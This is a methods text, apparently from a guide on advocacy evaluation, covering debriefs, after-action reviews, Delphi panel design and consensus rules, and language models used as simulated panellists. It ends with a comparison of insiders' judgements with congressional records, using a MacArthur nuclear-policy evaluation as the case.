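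This pattern may arise because supporters of a compromise have to decide what to give up, and each member cares most about a different part, while opponents of a bill only have to agree that it is bad. The movement's earlier history fits this explanation. Morariu and colleagues describe how immigrant advocates successfully fought bills in 1982 and 1984 that they found too compromised. They then split over the 1986 law, which gave about 2.7 million people legal residence but also introduced penalties for employers of undocumented workers. Some on the left considered it a sell-out.

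However, Morariu and colleagues report that coalition members also suspected each other of trying to gain control of the funds, which led to a "near split" in 2006. If this quarrel over money peaked in the spring, it could explain much of the division. An evaluator should therefore ask the advisory group how well members are getting along, rather than infer it from whether the campaign is attacking or defending.

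Advocates who agree with each other tend to settle on one version of events, which can make a debrief less reliable. To limit this, the evaluator can ask each participant to write their own timeline before the group meets, and interview one or two of them alone.

Advocates may be less candid in a debrief held soon after the events. Bagnell Stuart's article, published while the campaign was still running, mentioned division and internal discomfort. The near split over money appears in the 2015 retrospective, which drew on interviews from 2014, years after a successor had replaced the coalition. A debrief is the better source for the order of events, but an evaluator who wants to know about the quarrels may have to interview people again later.

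### What advocates can testify to

Someone who attended a meeting can say when it took place, who else was there and what arguments they made. Several participants together can usually establish the order of events and who made the main decisions. Their account of the arguments can also give coders of later bellwether interviews the dated record of messages they need.

Advocates cannot establish that an issue became more salient to people they never met. In April 2006, the coalition's leaders spent their days with marchers, allies and the legislators willing to see them, so they could easily have concluded that everyone in Washington was talking about immigration. Bellwether interviews give an outside view of the same period.

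Advocates are also poor witnesses to other people's motives. A lobbyist can report an aide's remark that the marches had changed a senator's mind, but the aide may have been flattering a visitor. Similarly, the coalition's members could describe what they did before the window opened without knowing whether it would have opened anyway. Morariu and colleagues credit the campaign with helping to open it. But Atlantic had judged in 2004, when the coalition was just starting, that 2006 was the earliest likely date, so it presumably thought the timing depended partly on other things.

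### From a story to a checkable entry

Suppose a coalition member says in a debrief, "We got to the senator's people just in time, and they put family reunification back in." This statement is too vague to disprove, but the evaluator can break it down into details that a document might confirm or contradict.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Date | 9 May, in the afternoon |
| People | The coalition's lobbyist and the senator's legislative director |
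| How the speaker knows | The lobbyist told her the next morning |
| Argument | Without the clause, the churches would stop supporting the bill |
| Claimed result | The senator's office restored the clause |
| Documents that should exist | A calendar entry, a follow-up email with proposed wording, and dated drafts of the amendment |
| What would count against it | A draft from before 9 May that already contains the clause |
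| Result of the check | The calendar and email confirm the meeting. A draft dated 8 May contains the clause |

The meeting happened, but it cannot be the reason the clause returned. An earlier conversation might be, so the evaluator next asks who spoke to the senator's office before 8 May. If the evaluator writes down in advance what would count against the claim, it is harder to explain away a draft that contradicts it.

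The evaluator should also interview the lobbyist, since the original speaker was only repeating what she had heard. As with policymaker ratings, other members who heard the story from the lobbyist do not count as separate witnesses.

People rarely remember exact dates, but they can often place a conversation before or after a public event, so it helps to bring a printed timeline to the debrief. A timeline for 2006 would include the bill's introduction on 7 April, the largest marches and the Senate vote.

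Some true claims will fail the check because they rest on a corridor conversation that nobody wrote down. The evaluator should mark claims with no supporting document as unconfirmed and keep them separate from claims that a document contradicts. A missing document is more suspicious when the person would normally have produced one. For example, a lobbyist who emails proposed wording after every meeting should have sent some after the meeting in question.

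### After-action reviews

Coffman and Reed compare the debrief to an after-action review, a structured discussion that the US Army developed in the 1970s. *Enhancing your practice*, an article on debriefing in radiology, traces the review to two earlier practices. In the Second World War, Army historians interviewed soldiers immediately after battle to document what had happened. Senior leaders also used to critique a unit's performance in lectures, usually in a negative tone. The review replaced the lecture with open questions, so that soldiers could work out for themselves what had gone right and wrong. *Foundations of the After Action Review Process* (Morrison and Meliza, 1999) says it became the Army's main way of giving feedback after unit training exercises. The intense-period debrief is closer to the historians' interviews, because Innovation Network devised it to fill gaps in a record.

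The U.S. Army Research Institute explains that reviews are necessary because confusion and stress hide how individual actions led to the result. The same is probably true of a hectic month in Congress, which is another reason to treat one participant's explanation with caution.

QIC-WD's *After-Action Reviews* (2021), a summary for child welfare agencies, notes that reviewers commonly ask what was supposed to happen before asking what did happen. Coffman and Reed's questions don't cover what was supposed to happen. This is worth adding because people who know the outcome easily convince themselves they saw it coming. A plan written before the window opened is a better guide to what they expected than their memory.

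Research on debriefs has found large benefits. In *Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?* (2013), Tannenbaum and Cerasoli combined 46 samples and found that debriefed people and teams outperformed comparison conditions by 0.67 standard deviations, or 0.54 without three outlying studies. They call the first figure a 25 percent improvement, which appears to refer to a gain in rank. If scores follow a bell curve, the average debriefed participant would outperform about 75 percent of the comparison group instead of 50 percent. In *A Meta-Analysis of the Effectiveness of the After-Action Review (or Debrief)* (2021), Keiser and Arthur found an effect of 0.79 standard deviations across 61 studies, using a broader range of outcomes.

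These figures offer advocacy evaluators only limited reassurance. They measure whether people do better after a debrief, and a coalition could learn something useful even from an inaccurate account of why it lost. Also, 40 of Tannenbaum and Cerasoli's 46 samples came from simulations, where a team can soon repeat a similar task. The immigration coalition had to wait until May 2007 for its next opportunity, which involved a different bill.

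Keiser and Arthur found that reviews worked better with objective records such as video. Advocates have no recordings of their private meetings, so their logs and emails are the nearest equivalent.

The evidence on facilitators is mixed. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli found an effect of 0.75 with a facilitator and 0.25 without one, but only two samples lacked a facilitator. Keiser and Arthur, who drew on more studies, found that reviews focused on a team worked best when the team led them. In *Facilitator-guided vs self-guided debriefing in immersive virtual reality paediatric emergency training*, a small randomised trial, teamwork scores rose by 1.2 points after guided sessions and 1.4 after self-guided ones, although participants rated the guided sessions as more effective. A coalition that only wants to learn from a campaign may therefore do just as well without an evaluator, but a foundation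 that wants evidence still needs one, because someone with no stake in the campaign has to ask for dates and documents.

The foundation's interest can make participants less forthcoming, though. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli count a session as a debrief only if its main purpose is improvement, because people share less when they expect to be punished for what they say. Advocates have some reason to expect punishment. A consultant told Morariu and Brennan that many advocacy grantees panic when a funder mentions evaluation, because they think they will have to show a policy win. The evaluator can agree with the foundation beforehand to keep the raw notes and share only the checked entries, including any that documents contradicted.

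## Running a Delphi panel

Well-informed people can disagree about whether legislators now take an issue more seriously, even with a checked debrief, two waves of interviews and a table of ratings. In a Delphi panel, the experts never meet and don't know who gave which answer. This avoids the risk that they would simply follow the most senior member, as they might in a group discussion.

### Where the method came from

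The Delphi method comes from the RAND Corporation, a Californian research organisation that did much of its early work for the US Air Force. RAND's researchers wanted better ways to combine expert opinions, and one early project pooled horse-racing handicappers' published predictions, which anyone could check within a day. Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer added repeated questioning with feedback in 1953. They wrote in *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (1963) that their aim was to obtain "the most reliable opinion consensus" of a group of experts.

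*The Delphi Method* (Dalkey, 1969) lists three defining features, each meant to correct a fault of committees. Anonymity reduces the influence of dominant people, and Dalkey noted that how much someone talks has very little to do with how much they know. Repeated rounds with controlled feedback keep the exchange on the question, because the organiser passes on only a summary. The group's answer is a statistic, usually the median, so the panel can produce one even if its members still disagree.

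*Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967) explains the early forecasting version, in which the organiser sends out four questionnaires in turn. Experts whose answers lie outside the interquartile range (the middle half of the group's answers) then have to defend or reconsider them.

Murray Turoff's policy Delphi, described in a chapter of Linstone and Turoff's *The Delphi Method* (1975), is designed to bring out disagreement rather than consensus. The organiser recruits people with opposing views and looks for the best case for each option. A panel that ends up divided is a success if everyone can see the reasons for the division.

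The RAND/UCLA appropriateness method adapts Delphi to medicine. Fitch, Bernstein and colleagues' *The RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method User's Manual* includes a form that describes many types of patient with angina, and panellists rate two treatments for each type on scales from 1 to 9. They usually rate alone, discuss the results and rate again, but they do not have to agree. The organiser classes each treatment as appropriate, uncertain or inappropriate based on the median rating and how much the panellists disagree.

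An evaluator who asks whether legislators paid more attention to preschool is asking a question of fact, so the closest model is the forecasters' use of Delphi, although the answer may never become public. Policy Delphi is a better choice when advocates want to know what to do next. The appropriateness method's rules are worth borrowing in either case because they distinguish a divided panel from an unsure one.

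There seem to be few published examples of evaluators using Delphi panels to judge influence on policy. ROMPER, the online process in which experts rate policies over three rounds, is similar, but its experts judge the policies, not the people who campaigned for them. Most of the evidence on how well Delphi works comes from general-knowledge quizzes, forecasts and medicine, so applying that evidence to advocacy takes some guesswork.

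### The evidence file and the questions

The evaluator first assembles a file that gives every panellist the same facts. For a preschool campaign, it might include a timeline, counts of bills and hearings, the interview results, the advocates' dated messages, and a list of other events that could have drawn attention to the issue. Whoever compiles the file can steer the panel, so at least one opponent of the policy should be able to add documents. It also helps to ask panellists for a quick rating before they open the file, since any change afterwards shows how much the file influenced them.

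"Did the debate change?" is a poor question for a panel. One panellist may think of the newspapers and another of the senate. They may also have different starting dates in mind, and the change could be in salience or in framing. A usable item names the group, the period and the indicator:

*Compared with January 2024, how many members of the state senate's budget committee would have named preschool among their top three spending priorities in December 2025? (1 = fewer than half as many, 5 = about the same number, 9 = more than twice as many)*

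Each item should ask only one thing. A panellist who thinks preschool rose on the committee's agenda because of a budget surplus cannot give a clear answer to "The campaign moved preschool up the agenda." The evaluator should ask about the rise in one item and its possible causes in others, although experts may not be able to identify the causes. The panel should also rate a comparison issue on the same scale. Every item needs a "cannot judge" option, because otherwise panellists who know nothing about the committee will tend to choose 5.

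### Choosing the panel

For this item, the evaluator needs people who watched the committee from different positions. Reporters, former staff and other outsiders who can check policymaker ratings would be suitable. The advocates are more useful as a source of documents.

A varied panel matters for the later rounds too. In their review *Group-based judgmental forecasting*, Wright and Rowe conclude that changes of opinion after deliberation are most likely to be appropriate when the group is mixed and the process protects minority opinion.

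Larger panels are more accurate, at least on quiz questions. When Dalkey built artificial groups from individual students' answers, the average error was still falling at 29 members, the largest size he tried. But a state capital may not have 29 people who know one committee well and have no stake in the policy. Akins, Tolson and Cole (2005), in *Stability of response characteristics of a Delphi panel*, used bootstrapping to simulate larger panels from 23 experts' answers. An evaluator can do the same with policymaker ratings, but the simulation can't show what experts who weren't invited would have said.

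The evaluator should expect to lose participants at each stage. Khodyakov, Hempel and colleagues (2011), in *Conducting Online Expert Panels*, contacted 259 specialists in health care quality. Of these, 119 agreed to take part, 91 completed the first round and 79 completed the last, even though each of the three phases took only a week.

### Deciding what counts as consensus

The evaluator should write down the consensus rule before the first round, which many researchers apparently do not do. *How does AI perform compared to human expert panels in medical Delphi studies?* (Pantanowitz, Manko and colleagues, 2026) cites a systematic review in which most Delphi studies had no formal criterion for consensus, although most of them still reported whether the panel had reached it.

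An invented example shows how much the rule matters. Nine panellists rate the preschool item twice:

- Round one: 2, 3, 3, 5, 6, 6, 7, 8, 8
- Round two: 5, 5, 6, 6, 6, 6, 7, 7, 7

The median is the fifth of the nine ratings in ascending order, which is 6 in both rounds. The quartiles are the third and seventh ratings. These are 3 and 7 in round one and 6 and 7 in round two, so the interquartile range falls from 4 to 1.

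An evaluator could apply several published rules to these numbers. The pathology panel that Pantanowitz and colleagues tried to reproduce required an interquartile range of no more than 1 on a 7-point scale. *Expert Consensus on Morphofunctional Assessment in Disease-Related Malnutrition* divided a 9-point scale into thirds and required at least two-thirds of the ratings to be in the same third as the median. Other studies set the threshold at 75 percent. *A conceptual framework and protocol for defining clinical decision support objectives* sets out the usual RAND/UCLA definitions. For a panel of eight to ten, agreement means that no more than two ratings are outside the median's third, and disagreement means that at least three are in the bottom third and at least three are in the top.

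| Rule | Round one | Round two |
|---|---|---|
| Interquartile range of 1 or less | No (4) | Yes (1) |
| Two-thirds of ratings in the median's third of the scale | No (3 of 9) | Yes (6 of 9) |
| 75 percent of ratings in the median's third | No (3 of 9) | No (6 of 9) |
| 75 percent of ratings above 5, meaning a rise | No (5 of 9) | Yes (7 of 9) |
| RAND/UCLA | Disagreement | Neither agreement nor disagreement |

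An evaluator who chose the rule after round two could report either a consensus that attention rose or no consensus. Even a rule chosen in advance has to suit the item. The middle third of this scale, from 4 to 6, covers a small fall, no change and a small rise, so a consensus there under the two-thirds rule would not tell the foundation whether attention had risen or fallen.

### Convergence and accuracy

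The panel's ratings converged between the two rounds, but the median stayed at 6, so it got no closer to the correct rating, whatever that was. Suppose an interviewer had separately asked the committee's members the question in both months, and their answers showed a fall that deserved a rating of 3. The median would then have been 3 points too high in both rounds, and the average error of the individual ratings would have risen from 2.6 points to 3.1. Two panellists would have given the correct rating in round one and then abandoned it.

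If the correct rating had been 8, the average error would have fallen from 2.7 points to 1.9. The ratings are the same in both cases, so the evaluator cannot tell from the convergence alone whether the panel became more accurate. The narrower range is also not a smaller margin of error, though it looks like one. The middle half of the ratings included the correct answer of 3 in round one, when it ran from 3 to 7, but not in round two, when it ran from 6 to 7.

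A panel can also appear to converge because people leave. If the three lowest raters had dropped out after round one and nobody else had changed their rating, the interquartile range would have fallen from 4 to about 2. As with policymaker ratings, the evaluator should calculate the change only for people who answered both times. It also helps to compare the first-round ratings of those who left and those who stayed.

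The evaluator should check who gave which ratings before reporting a median. If the 2 and the two 3s all came from reporters and the 7 and two 8s from former staff, the two groups may be seeing different sides of the committee. A median of 6 would describe neither group's view, so the evaluator should report the split.

### Between rounds

Each panellist should receive their own previous rating, the full spread of the group's ratings and the reasons people gave. The evaluator has to remove identifying details from the reasons, because a remark like "the chair told me over lunch" may reveal who wrote it in a small capital city.

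In RAND's experiments, Dalkey compared students who had to justify outlying answers, and who then saw a summary of the justifications, with students who saw only the numbers. The reasons did not improve accuracy. But his questions were of the kind "How many telephones were in use in Africa in 1965?", on which one student's reasoning is unlikely to contain much that the others lack. On an evaluation panel, a former staff member may know that the committee's chair stopped scheduling preschool hearings in March, which the other panelists could not learn from a median. Reasons are probably more useful to an evaluation panel than they were to the students, although no experiment seems to have tested this.

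They also help the evaluator distinguish learning from conformity. A panellist who changes a rating should say whether a new fact or the group's answer prompted the change. In the example, a panellist who moves from 3 to 6 after reading about a hearing she had missed has learned something. If she moves because everyone else gave higher ratings, her second rating adds nothing to the first-round median.

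The instructions should not push people towards agreement. Khodyakov and colleagues never asked their panellists to reach a consensus. *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025) tested deliberation between language models, using a prompt that told each model not to feel obliged to update its forecast. The same sentence would suit human panellists.

Rounds should stop when answers stop changing, even if panellists still disagree. *Optimizing deprescribing of hospital-initiated opioids*, a hospital study with 13 panellists, closed its survey after two rounds because reliability between rounds was 0.84 on the unchanged items, above its threshold of 0.70. In the preschool example, ratings changed a lot between rounds, which would justify a third. However, in one of Dalkey's experiments, accuracy peaked in round two and then fell. It seems sensible to run at most three rounds and include the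 ratings from each in the final report.

### How accurate Delphi panels are

RAND ran the first large test itself in 1968, when Dalkey and his colleagues put almanac questions to groups of students, mostly from the University of California, Los Angeles, and showed them the median and quartiles between rounds. The group's median became more accurate on 89 questions and less accurate on 51, and it did not change on 80. It improved on 64 percent of the questions where it changed, or 40 percent of all questions.

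Dalkey's explanation is that students who kept their first answers tended to be more accurate than those who changed them. Those who changed moved towards the middle of the group, which pulled the group's average towards the answers of the better-informed students who had kept theirs. A median shifts only if somebody crosses it, so general movement towards the middle, as in the preschool example, can leave it unchanged. Students also moved somewhat towards the correct answer, but the pull of the median was much stronger.

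He concluded that the answers had converged too much, because their spread shrank by more than the gain in accuracy warranted. In round one, a wide spread was a useful sign that the group might be far off. After feedback, groups with the same spread had larger errors. An interquartile range of 1 is therefore less reassuring in round two than in round one, and an evaluator who wants to convey uncertainty should use the first-round spread.

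Later experiments mostly favour Delphi over combining one-time answers or holding an ordinary discussion. *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (Rowe and Wright, 1999) reviewed studies that compared Delphi groups with groups whose members answered once and had their answers combined by the researchers. Delphi did better in twelve studies, worse in two and tied in two. Against ordinary discussion groups, it did better in five, worse in one and tied in two. The review found no consistent evidence that Delphi outperformed other structured procedures. These tallies don't show how large the improvement was, and on Dalkey's figures it was small.

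The harshest criticism also came from RAND. In *Delphi Assessment*, Sackman (1974) examined about 150 Delphi studies and found vague questions, hasty answers to complex issues and no systematic definition of an expert. He attributed the agreement they reported to "manipulated group suggestion" and urged institutions to drop the method until somebody had validated it against facts outside the panel. Helmer called the critique "singularly vituperative" and said it rested almost entirely on misconception. The journal *Technological Forecasting and Social Change* devoted a 1975 issue to the replies.

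Rowe, Wright and Bolger gave a more measured answer in *Delphi* (1991), arguing that laboratory versions differ too much from the original idea, especially in how expert the panellists are, for their results to count heavily against it. This seems right, but it also weakens the laboratory results in Delphi's favour. An evaluator can fix the vague questions Sackman complained about. His demand for outside validation is harder to meet, since evaluators often convene a panel because no record settles the question. But the panel can rate some items whose answers the evaluator has looked up and left out of the evidence file. If its ratings on those items are far off, its other ratings deserve less trust.

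### Whether another panel would agree

If a second panel of equally qualified people would have reached a different answer, the first panel's consensus depends partly on who happened to be on it. A few researchers have tested whether panels agree by giving several of them the same questions.

Khodyakov and colleagues randomly assigned specialists to four online panels, two small and two large, after balancing researchers and practitioners. Each panel judged which of 11 features define "continuous quality improvement", a term that hospitals use loosely. Disagreement within the panels fell in 36 of 43 judgements. Yet the four panels agreed on only 5 of the 11 features, and kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.36. Agreement was somewhat higher between the two large panels (kappa 0.38) than between the two small ones (0.24).

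A panel can reach a consensus that other panels don't share, so the results of a single panel can make an open question look settled. On one small panel, 5 of 12 people called one feature important in the first round. By the last round only 1 of 10 did, and the panel's disagreement had fallen by two-thirds. On the other three panels, between 50 and 59 percent still called the feature important.

Medical panels have done better on some questions. In *The Reproducibility of a Method to Identify the Overuse and Underuse of Medical Procedures*, Shekelle, Kahan and colleagues (1998) convened three nine-member RAND/UCLA panels for each of two operations. Agreement between panels (kappa) was 0.83 on when restoring blood flow to the heart was necessary, but 0.52 on when it was inappropriate and 0.51 on when hysterectomy was inappropriate. When the researchers applied each panel's criteria to real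 patients, the share of operations classed as inappropriate varied by 100 percent, which suggests that one panel's criteria produced twice the share that another's did. They advised against using the ratings alone to direct an individual patient's care. Lawson, Gibbons and colleagues (2012) later reviewed studies of the method and reached a favourable conclusion in *The appropriateness method has acceptable reliability and validity for assessing overuse*.

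Panels of reporters and former staff judging a committee's priorities will probably give less repeatable results than panels of doctors rating an operation, because they have much less shared knowledge than doctors get from clinical trials and common training. An evaluator with 20 willing experts can check repeatability by randomly dividing them into two panels of ten, keeping each panel's feedback separate, and reporting both results. The evaluator can still pool the first-round ratings of all 20, because the experts give those ratings before seeing anyone else's.

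### Reporting the panel

Researchers have published several guidelines on what a Delphi report should contain. The most relevant to evaluators is DELPHISTAR, which covers the social and health sciences. *Delphi studies in social and health sciences* describes how the guideline's developers ran their own Delphi panel to write it, keeping the items that at least 75 percent of respondents scored 6 or 7 out of 7. Only 91 of the 1,072 experts they invited completed the first round. The main alternative, *ACCORD (ACcurate COnsensus Reporting Document)*, covers all consensus methods in biomedicine. *An introduction to Delphi studies and consensus methods for genetic counselors* (2025) notes that both are too new for anyone to know how widely researchers will adopt them.

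An advocacy evaluation that uses a Delphi panel needs to report the exact items, the evidence file, the consensus rule and the date the evaluator fixed it, and the number of people in each category who accepted the invitation and finished. It should also show the distribution of ratings in every round, because most of the problems in the examples above would not be visible from a final median.

Panellists' answers are anonymous, but the panellists themselves can be named. *Conducting Delphi surveys in medical education research* (2026) recommends naming the experts who consent and suggests attaching a list of their qualifications or a disclosure of conflicts of interest. If a campaign's success is disputed, readers will want to know whether any of the panellists had worked for it.

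### Language models as panellists

Lorenz and Fritz (2026) write in *Scalable Delphi* that a three-round Delphi study typically takes three to four months. They replaced the experts with language models, each told to answer as a particular kind of specialist, and had another model write the summaries between rounds.

The simulated experts did well on questions with known answers. Lorenz and Fritz hid one AI system's success rate on a set of computer security tasks and asked a panel of five to estimate it in a single round from the other systems' results. Panels running on GPT-5.1 or Claude Opus 4.1, both since superseded, were off by about 5 or 6 percentage points on average, and their estimates correlated with the true rates at 0.91 to 0.98. When the researchers removed the names of the systems and the tests, the correlation became slightly negative on two of the three sets of tasks. The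 models evidently relied on prior information about the systems, and they would have far less about most members of a state senate committee.

The simulated panels also came fairly close to human ones. Two panels of human security experts had estimated an attacker's chance of successfully developing malicious software with an AI system's help, and their answers differed by 16.6 percentage points on average. The GPT-5.1 panel came within 5 points of one of them and the Claude panel within 13. The result also shows how much equally qualified human panels can disagree, since these two differed more from each other than either simulated panel did from the closer human one.

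Five simulated experts do not give five independent opinions. In another of Lorenz and Fritz's tests, different personas on the same model started 2.4 points apart and ended 0.5 apart after feedback. Two different models given the same persona started 4.8 points apart and ended 4.4 apart. A large panel therefore means little if one model simulates every expert, as in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which used a single small OpenAI model to simulate 50 experts in 40 roles.

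The 24 human experts in the pathology study by Pantanowitz and colleagues had reached consensus on 141 of 180 questions about the future of their field, or 78 percent. In mid-2024 the researchers put the same questions to ChatGPT-3.5, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3, five times each at several settings, and treated the five answers as a panel. The models reached consensus on 83 to 100 percent of the questions, but even the best match gave the same median as the experts on only 47 percent. The researchers warn that the models' higher agreement reflects internal consistency and is not evidence of validity.

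Simulated panellists are also at a disadvantage in judging a shift in attention because they can draw only on the evidence file and the public material in their training data. Evaluators recruit former committee staff for what they saw in private, and a model told to act as a former staff member lacks that information.

A simulated panel is still a good way to test the items. In one of Lorenz and Fritz's exercises, the models' estimates of ransomware losses were far below the human experts'. The briefing gave both the share of victims who pay and the amount they pay, and the researchers could see from the written reasons that most of the simulated experts had multiplied the two, though the question was about the amount alone. After the researchers reworded the question, the GPT-5.1 panel came within 6 percent of the human median. An evaluator can run draft items through two or three models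 in an afternoon, check the reasons for signs that a question has two meanings, and rewrite it before any human panellist sees it.

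## Checking insiders' judgements against the public record

Even when bellwethers and a Delphi panel agree that legislators are paying more attention to an issue, they may be wrong. Evaluators can check their judgement against the legislature's extensive records of hearings, bills, speeches and votes.

Nobody seems to have run the most direct test, which is to ask bellwethers whether an issue had become a higher priority for legislators and compare their answers with what those legislators said and did. The closest study is an evaluation of nuclear policy work in the United States that compared interviews with the posts and votes of members of Congress. Its findings suggest that insiders can tell whether Congress cares about an issue. Other research gives less reason to trust their judgement of what the public thinks or of whether the terms of a debate have changed.

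### What the records leave out

| Record | What a rise suggests | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Hearings | A committee chair has given the issue scarce time | Interest among members who do not control a committee's calendar |
| Bills and cosponsors | Somebody drafted a proposal and others were willing to sign it | Work on a text that nobody has introduced yet |
| Votes | Leaders let the question reach the floor | Issues that never get there |
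| Speeches | Members want their view on record | Members who follow the issue but have no reason to speak |
| Members' posts | Members want followers to know they care | Topics too technical or too risky for followers |
| Budget lines | The legislature is willing to pay | Policies that cost nothing |
| News coverage | Journalists think the issue is worth a story | Issues that specialists settle among themselves |
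| Lobbying reports | Organisations are paying people to work on the issue | Whether any legislator is listening |

The largest gap in all of these records is private conversation. A legislator may discuss an issue with staff and colleagues for months before doing anything in public. Evaluators interview insiders mainly to learn about these discussions, so they cannot simply assume the public record is correct and judge the interviews by how well they match it.

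News coverage is easy to count but can be misleading. Berry and colleagues found that many of the issues in their Washington study were invisible to everyone except specialists. Optometrists, for example, wanted Congress to fund residencies for new graduates. When the researchers asked the optometrists' lobbyist about media work, he answered, "No PR." A count of newspaper articles on that issue would have stayed near zero whether Congress was ignoring it or about to act.

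Lobbying reports cover issues that get less public attention, but the number of groups lobbying on each one is often small. Baumgartner and Leech (2001), in *Interest Niches and Policy Bandwagons*, used more than 19,000 reports to study a random sample of 137 issues. The median issue drew 15 interest groups, while eight issues drew more than 300 each. Five more groups on a typical issue would be an increase of a third, but a single coalition could produce that increase by persuading its members to lobby too.

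Bill counts can be smaller still. If senators introduce 10 bills on an issue in one Congress and 15 in the next, the increase is no larger than its standard error (√(10 + 15) = 5). This formula assumes that bills are introduced independently, but one keen senator may introduce several, so the chance variation is probably larger than the formula gives.

### Nuclear policy in Congress

Between October 2014 and June 2020, the MacArthur Foundation spent $100.8 million on 228 grants to reduce nuclear risk. It wanted countries to stop producing the highly enriched uranium and plutonium that bombs require, and to eliminate their stockpiles. Some grantees briefed members of Congress and their staff. The foundation also paid for national security specialists to work as fellows in congressional offices.

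The evaluator was ORS, by then called ORS Impact. Its *2020 Evaluation & Learning Synthesis* (2020) covers the whole programme, but the findings on Congress are the useful part here because they combine interviews, posts and votes. The methods annex published by the MacArthur Foundation gives the numbers for the 146 interviews, conducted between May 2019 and May 2020.

| Group | Sought | Interviewed | Response rate |
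|---|---|---|---|
| Grantees | 85 | 77, in 87 interviews | about 90% |
| Fellows | 16 | 14 | about 88% |
| Officials | 40 | 21 | about 52% |
| Outside experts | 41 | 24 | about 58% |

Grantees and fellows gave 101 of the interviews, so more than two-thirds came from people whose work the foundation was funding. The 21 officials included some from the executive branch and from Europe, so fewer than 21 could describe Congress from the inside. ORS found officials mainly by asking grantees to name people they had dealt with, and grantees could decline if naming someone might harm a relationship.

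ORS conducted ordinary informant interviews, without the safeguards of the bellwether method. It explained their purpose in its invitations, so no mention of nuclear policy could count as unprompted, and it did not look for people unconnected to the issue. Some respondents also held back because the subject was close to national security.

The public record consisted of posts that a firm called Protagonist collected from more than 700 Twitter accounts belonging to members and committees, from January 2016 to November 2019. A search for nuclear terms found about 6,500 posts with enough content to analyse, about nine per account over almost four years. The terms included both "reactor" and "disarmament", so the search measured attention to nuclear energy as well as weapons. Unless someone removes them, a search for any word beginning with "nuclear" also includes posts about the Senate's "nuclear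 option", a way of changing its rules by simple majority.

A second organisation, Foreign Policy for America, built a scorecard covering six Congresses, beginning with the one elected in 2008. It coded each piece of nuclear legislation as consistent or inconsistent with disarmament, nonproliferation and peaceful use, and excluded anything too complex to classify. Each legislator's score was the percentage of their votes and cosponsorships that fitted those principles. The scorecard left out floor statements and letters, so a member who campaigned hard without sponsoring anything would have looked inactive.

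The interviews, posts and votes all indicated that Congress paid nuclear issues little attention and divided over them by party. Nuclear issues made up less than 1 percent of members' public output, and one interviewee said they were "very low on people's priorities." On the scorecard, support split largely along party lines, with no sign that the gap had narrowed since 2009–2015.

This agreement is fairly persuasive because the likely errors run in opposite directions. People who work on nuclear policy probably overestimate how much others think about it, while a count of posts misses whatever members of Congress say in private. If both sources indicate low attention, it was probably low. Grantees had some reason to describe Congress as uninterested, since that would help explain slow progress, but the count of posts does not have that bias.

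However, the agreement was about the level of attention, not how it changed. ORS interviewed most people once, so only the posts and the scorecard could show a trend. The number of members who posted often and consistently about nuclear issues rose 59 percent between 2016 and 2019, from 17 to 27, but 27 members is still only about 5 percent of Congress.

The measure behind that increase also has a weakness. ORS generally identified the most active members as those at least one standard deviation above the yearly average in both how much they posted on nuclear issues and how many months they did so. If it counted the 17 and the 27 this way, every member could have doubled their nuclear posts without changing the result.

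The increase was not good news for the foundation either, because most of the frequent posters took positions that did not support its principles. Public statements by members of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, who spoke most about nuclear issues, became less supportive over time. An evaluator who only counted posts could have mistaken the increase for progress.

The evidence was less consistent on what members of Congress had learned. Grantees and fellows said that congressional offices now knew more about nuclear policy, and congressional staff said they valued the help. But the analysis of members' public statements identified only 11 "narrative champions," about 2 percent of Congress, who mostly spoke in support of the principles. Both findings can be true, since a member who is well informed about nuclear policy may choose not to discuss it publicly.

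The evidence for the private change is weaker than it looks, though. ORS's report lists members and staff who had hosted fellows among those reporting greater knowledge, but according to the annex, ORS could not speak to them. Some of these accounts presumably came second-hand, perhaps from the fellows.

Posts were also a poor guide to where Congress would act. From 2016 Congress provided $5 million a year for research on naval reactors that run on low-enriched uranium, a less dangerous fuel than the one the US Navy uses, and doubled the amount in 2019. In 2017 it allowed the energy secretary to stop building an over-budget plutonium fuel plant in South Carolina. Neither subject was among the five policy solutions that members posted about most, which included the Iran nuclear deal and two arms treaties with Russia. Officials and congressional staff confirmed in interviews that grantees had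 been active on both naval fuel and the plutonium plant.

In the most recent Congress, senators who had hosted a fellow introduced 13 of the 15 nuclear bills in the Senate. ORS did not know how far the fellows had influenced their hosts, because an office that asks for a nuclear specialist may already care about the subject. Even if the fellows did lead their hosts to introduce these bills, the bill count would partly measure the extra staff that the foundation had paid for, and would provide little information about the other senators.

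Advocates write part of the news record too. Some grantees placed opinion articles in members' local newspapers just before important decisions. An evaluator who counts coverage should leave such articles out, or the campaign's own output will look like evidence that others are paying attention.

ORS's staff compared the sources in group discussions, weighed them by quality and tried to reach a consensus. This was a sensible way to advise a foundation, but a reader cannot tell what they would have done if interviewees had reported a surge of interest that the posts did not show. The MacArthur Foundation warns against applying the findings to the nuclear field as a whole. Its later summary, in *Nuclear Challenges*, is more positive than the original and credits grantees with "a significant impact" on nuclear risk. ORS had found useful contributions to particular decisions, but no evidence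 linking the grants to changes in global stockpiles.

### What politicians know about the public

Politicians have strong reasons to learn what voters think, and researchers can check their beliefs against opinion polls. For *Bias In Perceptions of Public Opinion Among Political Elites*, Broockman and Skovron (2017) asked American politicians in 2012 and 2014 what their constituents thought about nine issues, and 3,765 answered. Politicians from both parties overestimated support for conservative policies, and Republicans accounted for much of the error.

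Good Authority, a political science site, reported that in an earlier version of this research, conservative politicians overestimated their constituents' conservatism by over 20 percentage points, and liberal politicians typically overestimated it by several points. A follow-up survey found no sign that an election campaign had corrected these beliefs.

For an evaluator, insiders' failure to correct the error is more worrying than the error's size. A constant error cancels out when the evaluator compares waves, but insiders who repeat an old belief after opinion has moved will report no change when there has been one.

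Politicians outside the United States also misjudge public opinion. For *Inaccurate Politicians*, Walgrave, Jansen and colleagues asked 866 politicians in Belgium, Canada, Germany and Switzerland to estimate the percentage of the public that supported various policies. They compared more than 10,000 estimates with actual support and concluded that politicians were hardly better at this than ordinary citizens. The politicians often got the majority view wrong, and they also misjudged their own party's voters.

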